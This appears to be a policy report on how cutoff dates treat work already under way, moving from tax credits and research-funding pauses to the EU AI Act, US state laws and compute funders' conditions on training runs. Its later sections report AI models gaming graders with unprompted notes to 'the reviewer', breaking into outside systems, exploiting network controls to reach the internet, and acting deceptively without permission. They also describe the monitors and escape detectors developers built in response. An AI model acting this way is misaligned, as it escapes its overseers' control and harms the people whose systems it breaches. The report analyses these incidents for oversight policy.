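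American developers have recently installed 40 to 50 gigawatts of solar power a year, so 200 gigawatts would take them four or five years, about as long as the IRS gives them to finish. If Wood Mackenzie is right, developers have secured the credit for nearly all the large solar projects they would have built by 2030 anyway, so the cutoff will exclude few of those projects.

PV Tech's interview suggests that developers rushing to meet the deadline spent the first half of 2026 concentrating on design and on buying equipment that would count as starting a project, with construction to follow. Three days before the deadline, Marshall (2026) reported in *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out* that many builders of large solar farms had planned ahead, so the cutoff might not be very disruptive.

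These figures don't show how many projects exist because of the deadline. Developers would have built some of them anyway, and others will never find a buyer for their power. Just after the law passed, Enverus estimated that 30 per cent of the solar projects and 57 per cent of the onshore wind projects waiting for grid connections would make economic sense without the credits. For projects like these, an exemption mostly gives money to developers who didn't need it.

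### Stem-cell lines from before 9 August 2001

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines came from embryos that scientists had already destroyed. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. A line qualified only if scientists had begun deriving it by 9 p.m. that day, the embryo was left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had given informed consent without being paid.

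Because the cutoff was the announcement itself, nobody could rush to start more lines before it. Unfinished work could still qualify, since a scientist needed only to have started the derivation by then. Bush said that more than 60 lines existed, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) eventually listed 78 derivations as eligible. Only about 21 ever became available to researchers, because some cells failed to grow into stable lines and some owners couldn't or wouldn't distribute theirs. The number of projects started can therefore be a very poor guide to how many will become useful.

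Researchers could still use private or state money to study newer lines under the policy. Laboratories that did both kinds of work had to keep the costs separate, and some bought duplicate equipment so that no federal money supported an ineligible line.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) measured the restriction's effect on American science. They counted later papers that cited the founding work on human embryonic stem cells, separating those by American authors from those by authors elsewhere. They compared these with papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists had also discovered it in the late 1990s, but research on it faced no such restriction. If American scientists had been losing ground in biology generally, they should have fallen behind in both fields.

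Furman and colleagues found that American scientists published 35 to 40 per cent fewer stem-cell papers than this comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American output then recovered, mainly because of scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners. These scientists probably found it easier to get other money or to use cell lines abroad.

The comparison is a good one, but it can't separate the cutoff's effect from everything else that affected stem-cell research. Political controversy may have put young scientists off the field, and some other governments were supporting it. The policy also provided the first federal grants for this research, so Furman and colleagues measured the combined effect of new funding and restrictions. President Obama removed the cutoff in March 2009.

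A compute funder might expect a similar pattern. Recipients with rich backers could move their work elsewhere, while the others would have to change their plans or stop. That would be bad for safety if the projects that moved were the riskiest.

### Pauses in virus research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make viruses more deadly or easier to spread. Supporters argue that these experiments help scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape.

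On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Scientists kept the grant money they had already received, but the government asked them to stop the experiments voluntarily. Whether a project counted as already under way therefore depended on whether the government had released its money, regardless of how far the experiment had progressed.

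Agency heads could grant exceptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. According to the New York Times, NIH director Francis Collins said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The exceptions were necessary partly because the definition was broad and covered work such as adapting MERS to infect mice, which scientists needed in order to test treatments.

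Vineet Menachery, Ralph Baric and colleagues combined part of a bat coronavirus with a mouse-adapted SARS virus. In their 2015 paper in *Nature Medicine*, they wrote that they had begun this work before the pause and that NIH had since reviewed it and allowed it to continue, but that reviewers might consider similar studies too risky to pursue. NIH could review 21 projects individually, but doing so for thousands would have been much harder.

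The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing proposals one by one. There doesn't seem to be a study like the stem cell one that measures the pause's effects against a comparison group, so it's unclear whether the pause made anyone safer. The exceptions show that it stopped less work than it first appeared to.

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order covered many more pathogens than the 2014 pause and applied to existing grants. A recipient that breaks the new terms can lose its current federal funding and be barred from life-science grants for up to five years.

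NIH asked its grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025. *Nature* reported that summer that the agency had flagged more than 40, including some on tuberculosis. The new policy was due in early September but had not appeared by then. A suspension with no reliable end date is particularly hard on a project already under way, because the laboratory doesn't know whether to keep its staff and materials or abandon the project.

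### Comparing commencement tests

These programmes used four main kinds of evidence that a project had started, or in one case finished. Each has its own weaknesses.

| Test | Cheapest way to qualify | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Do one small job of the right kind | A minimum share of the work and a date for finishing |
| Binding contract | Sign an order that is free to cancel, or backdate one | Proof that cancelling on the cutoff date would have been expensive |
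| Money spent | Buy equipment early and resell it if the project fails | A high percentage, and no exemption for the equipment's next owner |
| Finished product | Hurry the work, or declare it finished too soon | A clear definition of finished |

A simple calculation shows why the cost of starting matters so much. Let S be what the exemption is worth to a developer that completes its project, and L the money it loses on an early start if it never builds. If q is the chance that the project goes ahead, starting early pays when

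q × S > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as

q > L / (S + L)

Suppose a solar farm would cost $120 million, so a 30 per cent tax credit is worth $36 million. Under the 5 per cent test, the developer must spend $6 million. If it would lose all of that money should the project not go ahead, starting early is worthwhile for any project with more than a 14 per cent chance of going ahead. If it could resell the equipment for half price, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. Under the physical work test, the developer might order a custom part and risk only $500,000, which would make even a project with a 1.4 per cent chance of going ahead worth starting.

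Removing the 5 per cent test may therefore have made it cheaper for some developers to game the cutoff, though others found physical work harder because they needed permits or factory slots quickly. The IRS's ban on qualifying by buying what another company started earlier is a better protection, because equipment sells for less when it no longer carries an exemption. That raises L, so fewer doubtful projects are worth starting.

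EPA's significant-liability test comes closest to measuring L directly. EPA was right to reject letters of intent that the owner can cancel without charge, because their L is zero and accepting them would let almost any project qualify. The test also fits the main argument for exempting existing projects, that changing them would waste money their owners have already committed. But it takes more work to apply than a percentage or a photograph, because someone has to read the cancellation terms and check what the supplier had spent.

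A finished product is the hardest evidence to fake, but a test that requires one gives no help to a developer whose project is 95 per cent complete. The test may also encourage developers to rush. A rushed wind farm may need repairs later, but skipping an AI model's final checks to release it before a safety condition begins would defeat the purpose of the condition.

Research funders can also apply a cutoff to the date of their own award or payment. Recipients can't backdate it, and the funder already has the records. But the date is a poor measure of how much work is at stake. A laboratory that received its grant the day before the cutoff may have no work to lose yet, while another may be a week from finishing when it needs its next payment.

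## How AI laws treat models already trained or in training

The EU's AI Act sets the compliance deadline for a general-purpose AI model by the date it is placed on the EU market. The Act's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), a company that placed a model on the market before that day has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model released later must comply from its release, even if its training was nearly complete on the cutoff date.

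A provider, the company that develops a model and releases it under its own name, generally has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

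The exemption is a phase-in because it ends on a fixed date. For many models it may still be permanent in effect, since a company that withdraws an old model before August 2027 never has to make it comply.

### Release in the EU

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, whether or not customers pay. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. A US launch doesn't count, so a company that released a model in the US in May 2025 and in the EU in September missed the cutoff.

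The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of placing a model on the market, such as offering it as a download, through a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software use it. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Frontier developers often use a model internally before releasing it. Such use before the cutoff could have qualified a model for the exemption, and it could now bring a new model under the Act before its public release. The Commission wants to assess each case on its facts.

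A developer that released Model A in Europe in June 2025 and was halfway through pre-training Model B on 2 August would have two years to bring Model A into compliance, but no exemption for Model B. The Act had been available for a year, but the Commission published its guidelines only 15 days before the cutoff, too late to influence how Model B's training began.

There is little sign that developers rushed to beat the cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify for two more years to comply. If the company had valued that extra time much, it could probably have launched a week earlier. But this is only one case, and OpenAI had already said it would sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's requirements. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone for the first year.

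### What developers had to do about models in training

The Commission describes in its guidelines how it would treat models like B. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission asked companies to contact its AI Office if they expected difficulty complying for a model they intended to release after the cutoff, whether they had already trained it, were "in the process of training" it or were planning to train it. They were to explain how and when they would comply. For a model with systemic risk, the company also had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the cutoff. If companies followed these instructions, the AI Office learned about the largest training runs while it could still influence them.

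The two-week rule also applies to later runs. Companies reserve compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute to within 30 per cent before pre-training begins. A company that expects to exceed 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. A company that expects to stay below that threshold must keep tracking the model's total, because later training can take it over. The total includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data for training, but not safety tests or abandoned experiments.

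These early duties are hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run and expects providers to assess systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. One possible reading is that a company has no duties for a model it never releases, but if it does release one, it must have managed the risks during training. This reading doesn't explain why a developer must notify the Commission before anyone knows whether the model will be released. But the Act itself imposes that duty, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

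The Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk before the cutoff, so that they could still launch on time. This makes sense for a small company without experienced compliance staff, but it is harder to justify on safety grounds, since a company's first very capable model could be as dangerous as another company's fifth. The Commission also said it would take into account that outside evaluators were still developing their methods.

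Model B's developer probably benefited most from the year without enforcement. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, evaluate models or impose fines until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office planned to work closely with providers, particularly those that had signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Fines can now reach €15 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

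When these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the grace period was over. That is true for Model B, but Model A still has until August 2027. The exemption is worth less than it appears because the two models' legal duties start two years apart, but the dates from which the Commission can enforce them are only one year apart.

### When a developer doesn't have to retrain

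Some of the Act's duties concern data that a model learned from years ago. The Commission doesn't require providers of models released before the cutoff to retrain them or make them "unlearn" particular data if this can't be done for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be disproportionately burdensome. The provider must disclose and justify any such case in its copyright policy and its data summary.

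This fits Shavell's distinction between equipment and effort, because the provider does not have to redo past work but must still meet ongoing duties such as incident reporting.

Model B's developer has no such assurance, although it may have the same problem. If it collected the data for both models in 2023 and kept poor records, they would be equally hard to recover for both. It would have to raise the matter with the AI Office and hope for leniency. The Commission could have made the same allowance for any model whose pre-training had begun by the cutoff, without delaying the other duties.

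### When a modified model counts as new

An exemption for existing models needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new. The Commission applies different rules to the original provider and to other companies.

Anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, whether before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission applies the transition period to the whole lifecycle. Model A's developer could therefore put it through heavy reinforcement learning in 2026, release the result under a new name and apparently still have until August 2027 to comply. This seems to follow from the Commission's definition of a model, though the Commission may not have intended it.

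Outsiders would struggle to check such a claim, because companies often don't disclose which pre-trained model a new release is based on. If OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a base model it had already released in Europe, GPT-5 might have qualified for the exemption.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A model that meets this threshold counts as a new model with a new provider. The guidelines don't specify how the 2025 cutoff applies to such a model, but if it is first released after the cutoff, it is unlikely to count as already on the market.

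Suppose training Model A took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is one third of that, or 10²⁵. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a lower threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is one third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the risk is presumed, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

| Who modifies Model A | Compute used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its original provider | Any amount | Same model, with until August 2027 to comply |
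| Another company that knows the original figure | 5 × 10²⁴ | No new provider |
| Another company that knows the original figure | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | New provider, no exemption |
| Another company that can't find out or estimate the figure | 5 × 10²⁴ | New provider, no exemption |

The company in the last row does the same work as the one in the second row but has many more duties, only because Model A's provider hasn't disclosed its compute. A provider could therefore withhold this information to discourage other companies from building on its model.

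A company that becomes a provider only has to document its own modification and summarise the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess its model's risks.

Few companies are likely to cross the threshold. Running 10²⁵ operations at €2 per H100-hour would cost about €14 million to €18 million. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may be this large now, but it expects more in future.

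Removing a model's safeguards would take far less compute than the one-third threshold. That threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could still treat the modification as creating a new model if it significantly changed the systemic risk. But a company that relied on the published number would have grounds for complaint.

The rules also favour the original provider. If it uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to improve Model A, it keeps the exemption, while a start-up that does the same work must comply at once. The practical reason is that the original provider remains responsible for the whole model and will have to comply by August 2027 anyway. The advantage would be hard to defend if the exemption were permanent.

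### The 2026 amendments for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the finished products that people use. Some are high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. AI that performs a safety function in a product, such as a medical device or a lift, can also be high-risk. Many such systems run on a general-purpose model that another company developed.

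Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed the exemptions for systems already on the market. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Already on the EU market | Before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
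| High-risk system for uses such as hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product such as a lift | 2 August 2028 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as AI-made by 2 December 2026 |

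The exemption for high-risk systems covers a whole type and model. If a company has lawfully sold one unit by the cutoff, it can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. For example, a software company could sell a tool for screening job applicants to one Belgian employer in November 2027, then sell the same version to thousands of others for years. This is similar to the tax rule under which one turbine foundation could count as the start of a whole wind farm.

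That rule makes sense for a lift or a medical device, where the manufacturer would otherwise have to recertify a design partway through production. Software has no production line to disrupt, and the company can sell another copy at almost no cost.

It isn't clear how much a provider can change a system before losing the exemption. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment, but an exempt system may never have had one. Replacing the model inside a hiring tool with a much more capable one ought to count as a significant change, but a provider might argue that monthly updates from its supplier are just maintenance. The European Union could have avoided some of these disputes by listing a few changes that always count.

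The exemption from the rule on marking AI-generated content is much narrower. New systems have had to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, and existing systems have only four months longer to comply. A provider can often add such marks without retraining the model, so a short phase-in is reasonable.

The Act's bans apply to existing systems without exemption. From 2 December 2026, the bans cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system not meant to produce such material is also covered if such output is foreseeable and its provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The provider of an older image generator may therefore have to add safeguards.

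### Systems that may never have to comply

Critics of the amendments object that the delay widened an exemption. The cutoff for high-risk systems moves with the date the rules begin, so postponing the rules for hiring and credit systems by 16 months also exempted any system released during those months, unless its provider later changes the design significantly.

While legislators were still negotiating, Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, interviewed several of these critics. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and warned that it would give companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram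 Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, also expected some companies to rush their releases.

The main reply is that companies couldn't reasonably have met the old deadline. The Act lets them show compliance by following harmonised standards, which turn its general requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026. Several countries were also late setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

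Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that many considered the old timetable unworkable for industry. Her two positions are compatible, because a good reason to delay a rule isn't necessarily a good reason to exempt more systems from it. Legislators could have postponed the duties to December 2027 but kept the exemption for systems released before August 2026. Companies that released systems between those dates would then have had to comply when the standards were ready. This would have been harder for small companies that had to design products without knowing the standards, but a further phase-in could have helped them.

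The exemption may also matter less than the critics fear. Most software changes often, and a company that freezes its product to avoid the rules will probably lose customers to competitors with better products. Many of the most sensitive uses, such as policing and migration, mainly involve public authorities, whose systems must comply by August 2030. Data protection and discrimination law also apply to exempt systems. The concern is strongest for private systems that can stay profitable without much change, such as simple credit-scoring tools. Giving private systems a final compliance date as well would have addressed that concern.

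Others think the amendments did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right about the burden, companies will have a strong incentive to release their systems before the cutoff. This is still a prediction, since the cutoff is more than a year away.

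The amendments also made the cutoff easier to anticipate. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the standards, according to BDO Malta's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026). The rules would have applied to hiring and credit systems six months after the Commission confirmed that enough guidance was available, and to regulated products twelve months after. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates, but legislators made them the fixed start dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension.

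Companies may doubt that the new dates are final. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, so companies that had counted on a delay saved money that others had already spent on preparing. As Kaplow's argument about relief would predict, this gives companies less reason to prepare early for December 2027.

### California, New York and Illinois

US state laws on frontier AI have no clause like Article 111. They apply some duties to the developer as a whole and others to a particular model when the developer releases or changes it.

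California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute that a developer intends to use counts towards this threshold, so the law can apply from the first day of a run. All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish and follow a safety framework. Frontier developers have to publish a model report only when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

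New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 appears to use much the same triggers.

| Law | Training begins | Deployment | Substantial modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer comes under the law | Report on the new model | New report when the modified version is deployed |
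| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Appears to be the same | Appears to be the same | Appears to be the same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Notice to the Commission if the run is expected to pass 10²⁵ operations | Full duties, unless the model was on the market before August 2025 | Same model if the original provider changes it; one-third rule for other companies |

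These triggers make a separate exemption for old models less necessary. A model deployed before SB 53 took effect needs no report unless its developer later deploys a substantially modified version. A model still in training on that date needs a report when it is deployed, but its developer can prepare the report without changing the training run.

A developer can therefore have different obligations for the same model in Europe and California. If Model B was large enough for both laws and came out in December 2025, its developer had to comply with the EU's rules immediately but didn't need a report in California. California would require one if the developer later deployed a substantially modified version, even though the EU would still treat that version as the same model. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers and regulators may disagree about whether a round of reinforcement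 learning counts.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, tied stricter duties to the start of training. It would have required developers to secure a model and be able to shut it down fully before they began its initial training. Developers can't meet that deadline once a run has started, so lawmakers who use this trigger also need to decide how to treat runs in progress.

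SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The group is to recommend who should have access and on what terms. The law doesn't make its safety duties a condition of access, and most users would be far too small for those duties to apply. So any safety condition would have to come from the cluster's own terms.

### Reasons for the dates

European lawmakers explained some of their dates but not others. In the original Act's preamble, they justified an early start for general-purpose models by citing how quickly the technology was advancing and spreading. They justified the exemption for high-risk systems by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users, and the stricter treatment of public authorities by the need for public accountability. The preamble doesn't seem to explain why they chose two years for older general-purpose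 models.

The European Union gave fuller reasons for its 2026 amendments. It said the high-risk dates changed because standards and national authorities were late, and it feared these delays would significantly raise the cost of complying. The later date for regulated products preserved a gap already in the Act. Providers got four months for marking AI output so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". These reasons support giving companies more time, but they don't explain why an unchanged private system should never have to comply.

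California's SB 53 doesn't set a start date, so it took effect under the state's general rule that most new laws begin on 1 January, not on a date chosen with AI in mind. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, which gave developers about three months. That was probably enough because the law mainly requires large companies to publish what they do, but it would have been very little time to change how they train a model. New York's amended Act also starts on 1 January, apparently without a stated reason.

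## Applying a new funding condition to a training run in progress

The AI Act gives older models extra time to comply based on when a company released them. A compute funder can be more precise, because it knows how far along each project is and can apply some duties immediately and others later. It can add these duties only if the original award allows new conditions or the developer agrees to them.

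### What a developer can still do midway

A developer halfway through a run can usually protect whatever comes next, but it can't always repair what it has already done.

| Condition | What a developer can do from now on | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Restrict access and isolate the machines | Copies that thieves already hold |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Test the latest checkpoint | The chance to act on earlier results |
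| Monitoring | Watch the rest of the run | Behaviour that nobody recorded |
| Incident reports | Report new incidents and known old ones | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Choice of post-training tasks | Fix the tasks and return to an earlier checkpoint | The training since that checkpoint |
| Choice of pre-training data | Filter the remaining data | What the model has already learned |
| Records of early stages | Write down what staff remember | Logs that nobody kept |

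In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added monitoring to models already in development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, use tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, which is a substantial increase, but no model had to restart training.

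Developers can sometimes undo mistakes in post-training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks properly. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, changed the tasks and trained again. It lost only three days of training because it caught the problem early. Anthropic also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A developer that discovers such an error months later would have to discard much more training to undo it.

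Pre-training data is harder to fix, so the European Commission sometimes excuses providers of older models from retraining. A developer that wants better data must prepare it before the run. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well it behaves as intended), and was also working on its pre-training data and reinforcement learning tasks.

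Developers can't recreate missing records either. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines call for a way to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If a developer starts keeping these records on day 60, it may never know which data from the first 59 days to distrust. A funder could ask for an honest account of the gap and full records from then on.

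### The training pauses of 2026

Some developers stopped training while they made changes like these. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra is therefore a fairly close parallel to a funded model that becomes subject to a new condition during training, although OpenAI had written the rule in advance and decided for itself when the rule applied.

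OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared the workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It announced this pause on 18 August without giving the exact dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while the company did smaller runs and tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company had introduced new safety and security requirements, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI called the large run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted", so it's unclear how much training had taken place before the hold.

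The next pause began after a model in training exploited a gap in the network controls on 20 September and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch.

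Anthropic also paused part of its training after reporting on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for its pre-release models. During the pause, it built a detector for attempts to escape. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained suspended until they could be manually reviewed or the detector improved.

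| Pause | What stopped | Length | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | No separate figure |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A competitive cost, with no figure |
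| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | None |

Neither company has given a figure for the cost of a pause. Fortune (2026) reports experts' estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which is a different cost. The value of the paused chips would also be a poor estimate, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its products, and could presumably use some of the chips for other work. A grant recipient with one model and one allocation has less other work to switch to.

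The companies chose to pause and covered the cost with private money. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. That February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause in certain circumstances. These cases are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop and restart reinforcement learning, but very little evidence of how it would respond to a funder's order. They also provide little evidence about pre-training, since neither company has clearly described halting a large pre-training run partway. Halting one should be technically easier, because developers already restart such runs from checkpoints after faults.

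Financial commitments can make a developer reluctant to pause training. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 per cent of it. A company with commitments that large loses a lot of money when its chips sit idle. A developer using free public compute doesn't have that expense, but its allocation still has an end date, so pausing without an extension leaves it with a less fully trained model.

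Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. A funder could apply this by naming the safeguards that end a pause and letting a developer resume once it meets them, even if that takes only four days.

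### Which event counts as the start

If a funder wants to exempt runs that have already begun, it needs a test for when a run begins. Four events could plausibly mark the start, and a developer could exploit each of them.

| Event before the cutoff | How the funder can check it | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Award of the allocation | From its own records | Win an award with a vague plan, then train a riskier model |
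| Start of pre-training | From machine logs and a saved checkpoint | Start a token run and replace it later |
| Start of post-training | From logs, but only with the developer's explanation | Relabel late pre-training, or do a day of fine-tuning |
| Release | From public information | Skip final tests, or release a weak version and keep improving it |

A token run of eighty chips for a day would cost about €4,000 at €2 per chip-hour, and it could exempt a training run worth tens of millions. The funder could instead require the developer to have used at least a tenth of the planned compute by the cutoff, and to continue from the resulting checkpoint. A developer that discarded the checkpoint and started again would lose the exemption.

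Outsiders have trouble telling which stage of training a company has reached. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and was moving on to post-training as usual. There is no evidence that it had, but nobody outside the company could rule it out. A funder that runs the machines can see when a large job began and how many chips it used, but it would still need the developer's configuration files to know what the job was for.

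An exemption could also last much longer than the funder intended. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models. If a funder had exempted that base model without a limit, those later models could have been exempt too.

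The funder can prevent this by exempting a fixed amount of training. The award already states how much compute the project needs, so the exemption could cover that amount, plus perhaps 10 per cent for faults, and expire on the planned end date. Any further training would have to meet the condition. The award should also require the developer to report any training it does on other machines, because the funder can't measure that training itself.

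With these limits, the award date seems the best of the four events, because recipients can't backdate it and the compute requirement screens out those that have barely started training.

### Reviewing every run before it continues

A funder could avoid most of these disputes by exempting no runs and reviewing each one before it continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) takes a similar position, arguing that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain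 why a system is safe enough to develop, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

Under such a rule, the start date hardly matters. A run that began last year and one that begins tomorrow both need an acceptable case before their next round of training, so nobody gains by rushing to start.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review should work. The training team writes a case explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report on any flaws in the case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone later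 finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

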